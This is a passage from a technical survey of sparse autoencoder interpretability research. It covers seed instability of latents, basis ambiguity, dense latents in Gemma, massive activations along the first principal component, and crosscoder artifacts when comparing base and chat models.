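The first SAE needs two latents for a hue at 60 degrees and one for a hue at 0 degrees, and the second SAE needs the reverse. If all hues are equally common, neither SAE is sparser overall, so which one training produces can depend on the seed, a problem called basis ambiguity. If most colors in the data were at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the first SAE would be sparser and training would tend to favor it.

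Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic version with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which shared a plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs still recovered the plane itself better than chance. Basis ambiguity can therefore produce the pattern seen in GPT-2, but the team doesn't claim it explains every unstable latent there.

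The evidence from GPT-2 is also less clear-cut than finding the same plane twice would be. By the team's measure, the unstable latents spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. A random subspace of 480 dimensions would contain 62% of the squared length of a typical direction, compared with only 0.3% for a random plane, so much more overlap between runs would be expected by chance. The activations also vary most along the same directions in every run, which could draw the unstable latents toward the same region. A useful baseline would be to measure how well the main directions of the activations, found without any SAE, capture the unstable latents.

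Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect such ambiguity in real models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They found that in Llama 3.1 8B, concepts such as days, colors and temperatures lie along smooth curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. An SAE could represent a manifold with a few latents that together span it, or tile it with many latents that each cover a small part. The SAEs they trained did something in between. When the concept was calendar years, some latents fired on years with a particular final digit, while others tracked the decade. There are many equally good ways to tile a curve, so different seeds could easily produce different tiles. The main experiments vary the SAE's architecture and sparsity rather than its random seed, so this explanation of seed dependence is inferred from the geometry.

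Their results also matter for comparing subspaces between runs. Cosine similarity between decoder directions was a poor way to find the latents that belong to one manifold, because neighboring tiles can point in quite different directions. Measuring which latents fire together worked better. A researcher could use this to group the latents in each SAE, then compare the subspaces that the groups span.

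Latents can also fail to reappear under a new seed because the dictionary is the wrong size. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, SAEs had 160 latents for 80 true features. The latents matched the true features well (0.95) but matched less closely from one SAE to another (0.77), because several latents could represent the same feature equally well. With 80 latents for 800 features, the SAEs had too few latents to represent every feature, and the two scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

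In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a model can have one true set of features even though SAE latents depend on the seed. Under their assumptions, an SAE that is too small recovers the most common features, and a larger one also recovers some rarer ones. On two models that turn text into vectors, about 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to one with 131,000 latents. This fits Song's finding that common latents are the most stable. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that SAEs divide up activation space arbitrarily, though it doesn't prove that the matching latents are the model's own features.

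### The same dictionary can give different codes

Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still describe the same input differently. If the dictionary contains all six directions from the hue example and each input can activate up to two latents, a hue at 60 degrees can be described exactly by the latent at 60 degrees alone or by the latents at 0 and 120 degrees together. The two SAEs could therefore activate different latents on every such input.

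Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen however well the SAEs reconstruct their inputs. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and the same latent values, apart from order and sign. They prove that this holds if reconstruction is good, latents occur in enough different combinations, and the dictionary roughly preserves lengths:

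(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Df‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

Here δ is a small number, and f can be any combination of the latents active on either of two inputs. The six-latent dictionary breaks this condition. Adding the latents at 0 and 120 degrees and subtracting the one at 60 gives zero, so Df has length 0 while f has length √3.

On Pythia-160M, the team's ordinary TopK SAEs had an average matched cosine of 0.81, similar to Song's result. But the number of latents active in both SAEs was only 0.40 of the number active in either, or about 23 shared latents when each SAE has 40 active per token. Lim and colleagues found much better agreement for stable latents, which fired on nearly the same tokens as their matches (a median correlation of 0.90). The results are compatible because Nelson and colleagues included latents without a good match.

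Their attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Allowing latents to take negative values raised the overlap to 0.63 and the cosine to 0.87. Adding a penalty for violating the length condition lowered them to 0.53 and 0.86. A more powerful encoder then lowered them to 0.38 and 0.80, even though the version with that encoder had been almost perfectly stable on synthetic data. The theory helps explain why SAEs disagree, but it has not yet produced a reliable fix for real models.

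### Stability from a shared bias

If every run initialized its decoder with the same random directions and then froze them, all the latents would match perfectly, though training had learned none of those directions. Ordinary runs share subtler things, such as the training text, the architecture and the objective. If sparsity causes feature absorption in one run, it will probably do so in the others, and a "mammal" latent that fails to activate on pigs would reappear in each run with the same gap.

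The remedy is to change whatever the runs share. Gerasimov and colleagues changed the model to a random GPT-2. Few latents were stable there, so the text and the SAE's training can't by themselves explain most of the stability on the trained network. This doesn't rule out absorption, which may appear only once a model has learned the concepts involved.

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that 26% to 59% of latents matched between pairs of SAEs. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. A match across datasets is stronger evidence than a match across seeds, because a quirk of one dataset can't explain a latent that also appears with another.

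Even if a latent passes these tests, the model may not use it. Lim and colleagues point out that matched latents that fire on the same tokens can play different causal roles, and some stable concepts fail causal tests.

### Ways to raise stability

The simplest remedy is to choose a different kind of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds on layer 7 of GPT-2, including a hierarchical TopK SAE, whose single dictionary is trained to work at several values of k.

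| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

At similar sparsity, the more stable SAEs reconstruct less well. But the SAEs in the last two rows have the same explained variance, and the JumpReLU SAE has a third as many unstable latents, though it also has more active latents.

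Jedryszek and Crook instead added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. On a strict test that included both encoders and decoders, the share of latents common to three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But these percentages count only latents that survived training, and at k = 40 the penalty cut that number from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might do as well.

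They also report that steering with these latents succeeded 13.0% of the time, compared with 6.3%. But they left out 115 of the 300 sampled latents because these had no valid description. Counting those as failures would reduce the 13.0% success rate to 8.0%.

Researchers can also combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 latents that had the highest reappearance rates, and trained it briefly. The new SAE had almost the same explained variance as an ordinary SAE and similar benchmark scores. Some of its latents became less stable during the extra training, which suggests that less reproducible directions can help reconstruction.

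These methods make it more likely that two researchers will find the same latents, which helps them share labels or compare results, but they don't make the latents more faithful to the model. Pooling in particular selects latents that recur across runs, so it also keeps any that recur because the runs share a bias.

### Naming the unit

A researcher who reports that a finding is stable should say what came back. Suvorikova and colleagues distinguish three ways in which two latents can be the same: they can have the same decoder direction, fire on the same inputs, or have the same effect on the model's output. Two latents can point in the same direction and never fire together, or always fire together and point in perpendicular directions. For small changes, and if later layers act like a fixed matrix J, the measures are related by

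similarity of effects = similarity of firing × cos(Jd, Jd′)

where d and d′ are the two decoder directions. Latents that rarely fire together therefore can't have very similar effects across inputs, even if their directions match. Conversely, two perpendicular directions can have the same effect if J turns them into the same change in the output.

A network's causal effects can have a stable pattern even when SAE latents vary between seeds. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies neural networks that solve physics equations. SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds had an average matched cosine of only about 0.35, but a measure of how concentrated the causal effects were stayed stable when the researchers retrained the network itself. The first result varies the SAE's seed and the second varies the network's, so the comparison doesn't show that each SAE gives the same causal result.

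Braun and colleagues trained SAEs only to preserve GPT-2's predictions, and different seeds produced quite different latents with similar outputs. With these SAEs in place, the activations in later layers no longer matched the original model's, so the predictions may have come from a different computation. When the team also trained the SAEs to match the later activations, the latents became stable across seeds. Researchers who claim that SAEs from different seeds function the same way should therefore specify which effects matched, and whether they matched in later layers or only at the output.

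| Unit | What has to come back in a new run | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | One latent with a similar direction that fires on the same tokens | "Every run has a latent for percent signs." |
| Subspace | A group of latents with the same span, even if none of them match individually | "Every run represents hue in the same plane." |
| Function | The same effect on the model, whichever latents produce it | "In every run, removing the refusal latents makes the model comply." |

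## Remove a subspace and retrain the tool

If a subspace recurs in every run but the latents that span it don't, a researcher can test the subspace itself by removing it from the activations and training a new SAE on what is left. Suppose the suspected artifacts are dense latents. The new SAE should have about as many of them as the old one if SAE training produces them whatever the data, and few or none if they depend on something in the removed subspace.

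The procedure is:

1. Collect the decoder directions of the suspect latents.
2. Build an orthonormal basis for the subspace they span (a set of perpendicular directions of length 1), and make these the columns of a matrix Q.
3. Replace every activation x with x − QQᵀx.
4. Train a new SAE on the result with the same settings, and count the latents that have the suspect property.
5. Repeat the deletion and the training with a control subspace, and compare the counts.

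In the third step, Qᵀx gives the component of x along each basis direction, and multiplying by Q turns those components back into a vector. Subtracting that vector from x leaves the part perpendicular to the subspace.

The second step needs care when two decoder directions are almost exactly opposite. Two such directions lie almost on one line, and their small deviation from it may be noise. An exact basis gives that deviation its own dimension, so deleting the subspace also removes the activations' entire component along that dimension. A singular value decomposition orders the basis directions by how much of the decoder directions they account for, so the researcher can drop those that account for very little.

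### Removal and retraining in probing

The idea comes from work on probes. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which hides an attribute such as gender from linear classifiers. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the direction it relies on, and trains a new classifier on the projected vectors. Several directions can each carry part of the information, so one deletion is often not enough, and the researcher repeats the cycle until a new classifier can't beat chance.

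Retraining is essential because the old classifier reads only the deleted direction, so it will fail even if the information survives elsewhere. An old SAE's dense latents may likewise stop activating once their directions are gone, and only a new SAE can show whether others would replace them. Retraining a probe or an SAE tests only what the activations still contain. To test whether the model uses the removed information, a later method called amnesic probing puts the projected activations back into the running model and measures how its predictions change.

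Deletion also removes anything else that lies along the same directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of nullspace projection with a single projection computed from group averages. The single projection hid gender about as well and disturbed the rest of the space less, so randomly chosen words kept more of their nearest neighbors. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each projection also shortens the vectors, so enough projections would shrink them to zero. After that much deletion, a researcher would find no dense latents, whatever had caused them. The control should therefore delete a comparable amount.

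### Dense latents in Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues ran this test on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on a billion tokens of web text. For each size, they then trained two more SAEs, one after deleting the subspace spanned by the dense latents and one after deleting the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

The new SAEs, trained with the dense subspace removed, learned virtually no dense latents at either size, while the control SAEs still had many. This is good evidence against the idea that TopK training produces a certain number of dense latents regardless of its input. The paper also reports that the number of dense latents leveled off within about 100,000 training steps and stayed there. That is weaker evidence, because dense latents would also persist if they were a product of the training objective.

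The control matched the number of latents, but the team doesn't report matching the variance removed, which could differ greatly. A latent that is either off or on at a fixed value a, and fires on a share p of tokens, has a variance of a²p(1 − p). For the same a, a latent that fires on 30% of tokens has about 70 times the variance of one that fires on 0.3%. So the control rules out the possibility that deleting any group of latents would have worked, but deleting any equally variable subspace might still have worked.

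An SAE might still learn dense latents wherever the variance along a direction is high enough, whether the model always represents one quantity there or many rare features overlap there. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

A researcher can address this by measuring the share of variance that each deletion removes. With μ as the average activation and both sums running over tokens,

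share removed = Σ‖Qᵀ(x − μ)‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

The researcher can then build the control from high-variance directions outside the suspect subspace, adding them until they hold the same share of the variance as the subspace. This is impossible when the suspect subspace holds more than half of the variance, because less than half is left. In that case, the researcher can delete high-variance directions one at a time and see when the effect appears.

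Deleting a subspace gives the same result for every set of latents that spans it, so even a perfectly matched control would not show that each dense latent is a unit of the model's computation. The choice of basis is likely to be ambiguous here, because an SAE needs about two active latents to represent two quantities that are nearly always present, whichever pair of directions it picks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their dense latents may span the right subspace without aligning with the model's own representations. The model also did not run on the reduced activations in this experiment, so other evidence is needed to establish whether it uses the subspace.

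### Opposed pairs

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i the score

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where e is a latent's encoder direction and d its decoder direction. If both cosines are −1, the score is 1. Two duplicates would also score 1, but the team checked and found none. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, in GPT-2 as well as Gemma.

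A likely reason is that SAE latents can't be negative. If the model stores a signed quantity along one line, the SAE needs one latent for each sign. The line may belong to the model, while the split into two latents comes from the SAE. The pairs also complicate the control in the removal experiment. Fifty latents in 25 opposed pairs span only about 25 substantial dimensions, whereas 50 unpaired latents span up to 50.

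An earlier workshop version of the study, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the dense subspace was robust to the SAE's random seed but the dense latents were not. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern for unstable latents.

### What dense latents track

To find out what the dense latents do, Sun and colleagues sorted those in public JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six classes.

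| Class | What the latents track | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance beyond ±0.4 |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the intended way |
| Nullspace | A part of the residual stream with little direct effect on predictions | More than 20% of the encoder direction lies there |
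| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share an initial |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Part of speech predicts firing with an AUROC above 0.75 |
| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The team chose the cutoffs for illustration, and the classes cover less than half of the dense latents. Most of the tests are correlational, which makes similar classes hard to separate. For example, latents that track distance from the last period also tend to track distance from the last line break, because periods and line breaks occur together. In one check that went beyond correlation, the team inserted artificial line breaks. A paragraph-tracking latent ignored them, so it seems to follow real paragraphs.

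The team tested two classes by intervening on the model. Nullspace latents lie in directions that the unembedding matrix maps nearly to zero, so they can have little direct effect on which token the model favors. They could still affect the model's confidence, because the model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size before making a prediction. Suppose the part that matters for predictions has length 3 and the perpendicular nullspace part has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, and deleting the nullspace part reduces that to 3. The remaining part is then 5/3 times as large after the division as it would have been, which makes the predictions more confident and lowers their entropy.

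Ablating some nullspace latents changed the entropy of the predictions much more than ablating 50 randomly chosen latents did. For the pair with the largest effect, entropy fell. The effect shrank substantially when the ablation was repeated with the divisor frozen at its original value. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with random latents, because it uses the same edit both times, while most random latents probably fire rarely, so ablating them removes little. It supports the claim that the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence. Other nullspace latents had negligible effects on entropy, so the result doesn't extend to all of them.

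In the second test, the team studied context-binding latents. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The team steered Gemma toward one latent or the other as it continued such texts, and a second language model judged which latent's passages each continuation resembled. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in judgment went the intended way, compared with about half expected from a direction with no consistent effect.

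The meaning of the steering depended on the text. For the eleven best pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when comparing them with passages from the same text, but 53% to 80% when the passages came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions work like registers that hold whatever topic is current, but they can't rule out a general property that people find hard to name. Either way, a description built from many unrelated texts would probably make such a latent look meaningless, even though steering along it has a predictable effect.

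### The case for penalizing frequent latents

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from the opposite assumption, that frequent latents are often uninterpretable and an SAE might be better without them. Their target was the penalty used to train JumpReLU SAEs. It counts active latents, so on average it equals the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, and one latent that fires on half of all tokens costs as much as fifty that each fire on 1%. They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Up to a constant,

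penalty = Σ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀)

where pᵢ is the firing frequency of latent i and p₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With p₀ = 0.1, the latent that fires on half of all tokens costs 3.0, five latents that fire on 10% each cost 1.0 together, and fifty at 1% cost 0.55. Under the original penalty, each group costs 0.5.

The team trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most high-frequency latents and made reconstruction slightly worse, though the results still compared well with those of TopK and Gated SAEs. Average auto-interpretability scores showed no clear pattern when every latent counted equally, but the new SAEs tended to score better than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs when the team weighted latents by how often they fire.

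The weighting is sensible because, without it, an SAE could score very well by using a few uninterpretable dense latents to do all the reconstruction and filling the rest of its dictionary with latents for specific word pairs. But higher scores don't show that the penalty makes the SAE describe the model more accurately. In a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, which describes this work, a reader objected that frequent latents might be basis directions for a dense subspace. Splitting them into rarer latents would then improve the interpretability score while describing the model less accurately. One of the researchers replied that this was quite plausible, and the team had already listed it among its own doubts.

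An SAE trained this way can lower its penalty by splitting a dense latent, since five latents at 10% incur a third of the penalty of one at 50%, as calculated above. A researcher could use the removal test to check whether this happens, by training an SAE with the new penalty before and after deleting the dense subspace. If a group of moderately frequent latents disappeared along with the subspace, the penalty probably split the dense latents without removing what they represented. Until someone runs that test, the removal result from Gemma 2 2B is a reason not to treat a low count of dense latents as an improvement in itself.

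### Important latents that fail to recur

Removing a subspace can also expose artifacts among latents that look important. In many language models, early layers write extremely large values into a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens, often the first one, and attention heads then attend heavily to those tokens. These massive activations can put most of the residual stream's variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models tested.

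They trained TopK SAEs on each model with different seeds, and ranked latents by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. They counted a latent as recurring if another run had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to its own was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents did not recur in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

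The researchers then subtracted the PC1 component from every activation, trained new SAEs on the remainder, and added the component back to the reconstruction before passing it to the model. In the models where important latents had recurred less often than others, the recurrence rate for the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | All latents that recur | Top 50 that recur | Top 50 after removing PC1 |
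|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

No control can match PC1's variance in GPT-2, because all the other components together hold only 3% of the total. A random direction is a weak substitute, since it holds 1/768 of the variance on average. But several other comparisons support the explanation. In Pythia-160M, deleting PC1 raised the top-50 rate from 4% to 86%, and deleting up to 49 further components left it between 74% and 90%. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 held only 11% of the variance, the top-50 rate was already 96% and removing PC1 didn't improve it.

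The measure of importance matters too. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's positive values with other positive values of the same latent, instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred even with PC1 left in. In Pythia-1.4B, the figure was only 27.5% with PC1 left in and rose to 95.5% when they removed it. So the headline figure for GPT-2 depends partly on setting latents to zero, but the problem also occurs without zero ablation.

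### Many ways to rebuild one direction

In each SAE, between 38 and 106 latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles, together reconstructed PC1. Each tile points partly along PC1 and partly in other directions, and at most 2.6% of them recurred in another run. Latents with almost no component along PC1 recurred at the ordinary rate, and the few that pointed almost exactly along it recurred every time.

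A case with two latents shows why the tiles can vary. Let v be the PC1 direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, and choose an angle θ. Define two decoder directions

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If both latents have the value a/(2 cos θ), their parts along u cancel and the sum is exactly av. TopK training limits the number of active latents but not their size, so all choices of u and θ are equally good when the SAE has active latents to spare. One run may use u and the next a perpendicular direction u′. At θ = 60°, latents from the two runs have a cosine similarity of cos² 60° = 0.25, far below the threshold.

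The same example explains why tiles look important. At 60°, both latents have the value a. Setting the first to zero leaves a·d₂, which is 0.5a along v and −0.87a along u. The ablation halves the PC1 component, but it also adds a large component along u that was not in the original activation. To see which change raises the loss, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. In GPT-2, this reproduced 97.5% of the total rise in loss, even though the reconstruction of PC1 was intact. The ablation scores therefore mostly measured how much removing one canceling part damages the SAE's reconstruction.

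If this account is right, a penalty on the size of the latents should help. The two latents at 60° have values that add up to 2a, while a single latent pointing along v needs only a. The researchers added an L1 penalty of weight β to TopK training on GPT-2, with five seeds at each setting. The share of the top 50 that recurred rose steadily:

| β | Top 50 that recur | Active latents | Unexplained variance outside PC1 |
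|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.00 | 13.94% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 63.97 | 13.89% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.80 | 13.87% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.47 | 13.87% |

Sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed, so they can't explain the improvement. The number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to 1,307, and they still filled 73% of the top 50, so the penalty didn't simply replace the tiles with one latent along PC1. But 72% of these latents now recurred, compared with 3% before. The penalty seems to make one arrangement preferable to the others, and that arrangement is more complicated than the two-latent example suggests.

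Results from other types of SAE fit the same explanation. This comparison ranked only the 1,500 latents with the largest average squared values, so the TopK figures differ somewhat from those above.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11.0% | 100.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 86.0% | 98.5% |
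| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 33.0% | 32.0% | 47.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 62.0% | 61.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 97.0% |

The ReLU SAE is the only type that penalizes the values used in the reconstruction, and the only type whose top latents recur reliably in every model. A Gated SAE penalizes the part that decides whether a latent fires, but not the separate parameters that set the latent's size. Adding a penalty on size to the Gated SAE for GPT-2 raised its recurrence rate from 11% to 98%. Gated results are also sensitive to the penalty's weight. For Pythia-6.9B, raising the weight from 7 to 8 increased the rate from 15% to 77%.

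The researcher chose the penalty, and it selects one of many equally accurate descriptions of PC1, so these results don't mean the ReLU latents are more faithful to the model.

### How one direction inflates explained variance

A dominant direction also distorts the most common reconstruction score. Let w be the share of variance along PC1. The unexplained share of the total variance is

U = w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

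where U₁ is the unexplained share along PC1 and U₂ is the unexplained share everywhere else. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so U₁ is close to zero and the first term drops out. For GPT-2, w is about 0.97 and U₂ about 0.14, which gives

U ≈ 0.03 × 0.14 = 0.0042

The SAE therefore explains 99.6% of the variance overall but misses 14% of the variance outside PC1. An SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would still score 97%. Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case, where the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance overall but misses 33% of the variance outside PC1.

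Whether a published SAE has this problem depends on how its makers prepared the activations. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 first rescale each activation to a standard size. The unexplained share of variance outside PC1 is 1.03 times the overall share on the rescaled activations, but 10.9 times on the original ones. For Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs trained without the most extreme activations, the typical ratio was about 99 on all tokens. In the early and middle layers, it fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations. Researchers who compare explained variance across models should therefore also report it outside PC1 and state which tokens they included.

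Removing PC1 before training also improved the reconstruction of everything else. The unexplained share outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1. The SAEs trained without PC1 had a small advantage, because they used the PC1 component in addition to 64 latents per token. With 63 latents plus that component, or 64 numbers in total, they kept 68% to 80% of the gain in three models and nearly all of it in Qwen.

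### A real direction with arbitrary latents

None of this makes PC1 itself an artifact, because the models clearly depend on it. When Delisle and Tan set the PC1 component to its average value in the running model, prediction loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2 and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Doing the same to a random direction raised the loss only to 3.94 and 2.59, respectively, though a random direction carries too little variance to be a matched control.

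In a closer comparison, the researchers kept the PC1 direction but replaced each token's component along it with the average for the token's position in the text. GPT-2's loss returned almost to normal, at 3.933, so GPT-2 seems to need little from PC1 beyond a value that depends on position. Qwen's loss was still 4.44, so position alone can't replace PC1 in that model.

Training also made this direction dominant, at least in Pythia-160M. PC1 held 92% of the variance in the middle of the trained network but only about 4% in three networks with random weights. So the model learned this direction and uses it, but most of the latents that describe it aren't reproducible. A researcher could wrongly dismiss the direction after examining only the latents, or could trust the ablation scores and base an explanation of the model on latents that another seed would replace.

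The tiles were also useless in a test of grammar. The researchers tried to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" by picking five latents from the top 50 and copying their values from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they excluded latents even slightly aligned with PC1 from the ranking, it worked 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where tiles did not dominate the ranking, it worked about 65% of the time with or without this exclusion.

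That exclusion needs no retraining, so it is the easiest remedy for someone with an existing SAE. Delisle and Tan left out latents whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed less than 4% of the active dictionary, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recurred. In GPT-2, leaving the first token out of the importance calculation also raised the recurrence rate, from 5.5% to 70%. This is less promising for Qwen, where PC1 still held 99.7% of the variance without the first token.

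Neither remedy makes the rest of the dictionary more stable. With PC1 removed before training, 44.3% of all GPT-2 latents recurred, compared with 46.6% in the standard SAEs.

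## Change the tool's architecture and settings

Delisle and Tan found that whether the most important latents recurred depended heavily on whether SAE training penalized the size of latents. Researchers can test for this kind of dependence by keeping the model and the data fixed and changing the tool's objective, encoder, dictionary size or sparsity. A pattern that belongs to the model should usually appear with tools that have different built-in assumptions. If it vanishes when only the objective changes, it may be an artifact of the objective.

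### Latents that seem exclusive to a chat model

The clearest case comes from crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024 to compare two models. Developers make a chat model by training a base model, which only continues text, to hold conversations. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained jointly on both models' activations. Each latent j has one value fⱼ, computed from both models, and two decoder directions, uⱼ for the base model and vⱼ for the chat model. Leaving out the offsets, the reconstructions are

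x̂(base) = Σ fⱼuⱼ and x̂(chat) = Σ fⱼvⱼ

If uⱼ has length zero, the latent contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction, so it looks like something that chat training added. Researchers measure this with the relative norm difference,

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖v‖ − ‖u‖) / max(‖u‖, ‖v‖))

which is 1 for a latent with only a chat direction, 0 for one with only a base direction, and 0.5 when the lengths are equal. They call latents with Δ of at least 0.9 chat-only.

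Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It had 3,176 chat-only latents. They suspected the L1 penalty, which for a crosscoder is

penalty = λ Σ fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖)

and identified two ways in which it can make a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model.

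In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a useful base direction. Suppose a latent has the value 1 whenever a concept is present, and the concept has strength a in one model's activations. If the decoder direction points the right way and has length s, the concept adds (a − s)² + λs to the loss. The loss is lowest at s = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is no more than λ/2. With λ = 0.8, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model gets a direction of length 0.6, while the same concept at strength 0.4 in the base model gets none. Δ is then 1, though the true strengths would give 0.8.

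In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two latents, one for each model. If both directions have length 1, a single shared latent with value f adds a penalty of 2λf to the loss. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same value add λf each and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. Splitting can even use fewer latents when the concept occurs on partly different inputs in the two models. An accurate description then needs three latents (one for inputs where both models have the concept and one for each model alone), but two latents achieve the same loss.

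### Looking for the latent in the base model

To check whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model, Minder's team developed latent scaling. They take the latent's values and its chat direction, and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations hᵢ:

β(base) = Σ fᵢ(v·hᵢ) / (‖v‖² Σ fᵢ²)

where i runs over tokens. In the simple case where the latent is either on (1) or off (0), and v has length 1, β is the concept's strength in the base model multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. The team computes β for the chat model in the same way and takes the ratio

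ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it about equally.

The same calculation can identify the cause if the researcher fits the latent separately to the base reconstruction and to the reconstruction error. Complete shrinkage leaves the concept out of the reconstruction, so it appears in the error. In latent decoupling, the concept appears in the reconstruction because other latents have reconstructed it.

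The team then trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents without penalizing decoder lengths. This removes the pressure that causes complete shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because a decoupled pair takes up two of the available places instead of the one a shared latent needs. They repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models, counting a latent as falsely exclusive if ν was above 0.6.

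| Models compared | L1: exclusive latents | False | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

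In the last two comparisons, BatchTopK made no false claims because it found no exclusive latents, which is weaker evidence in its favor than a low error rate would be.

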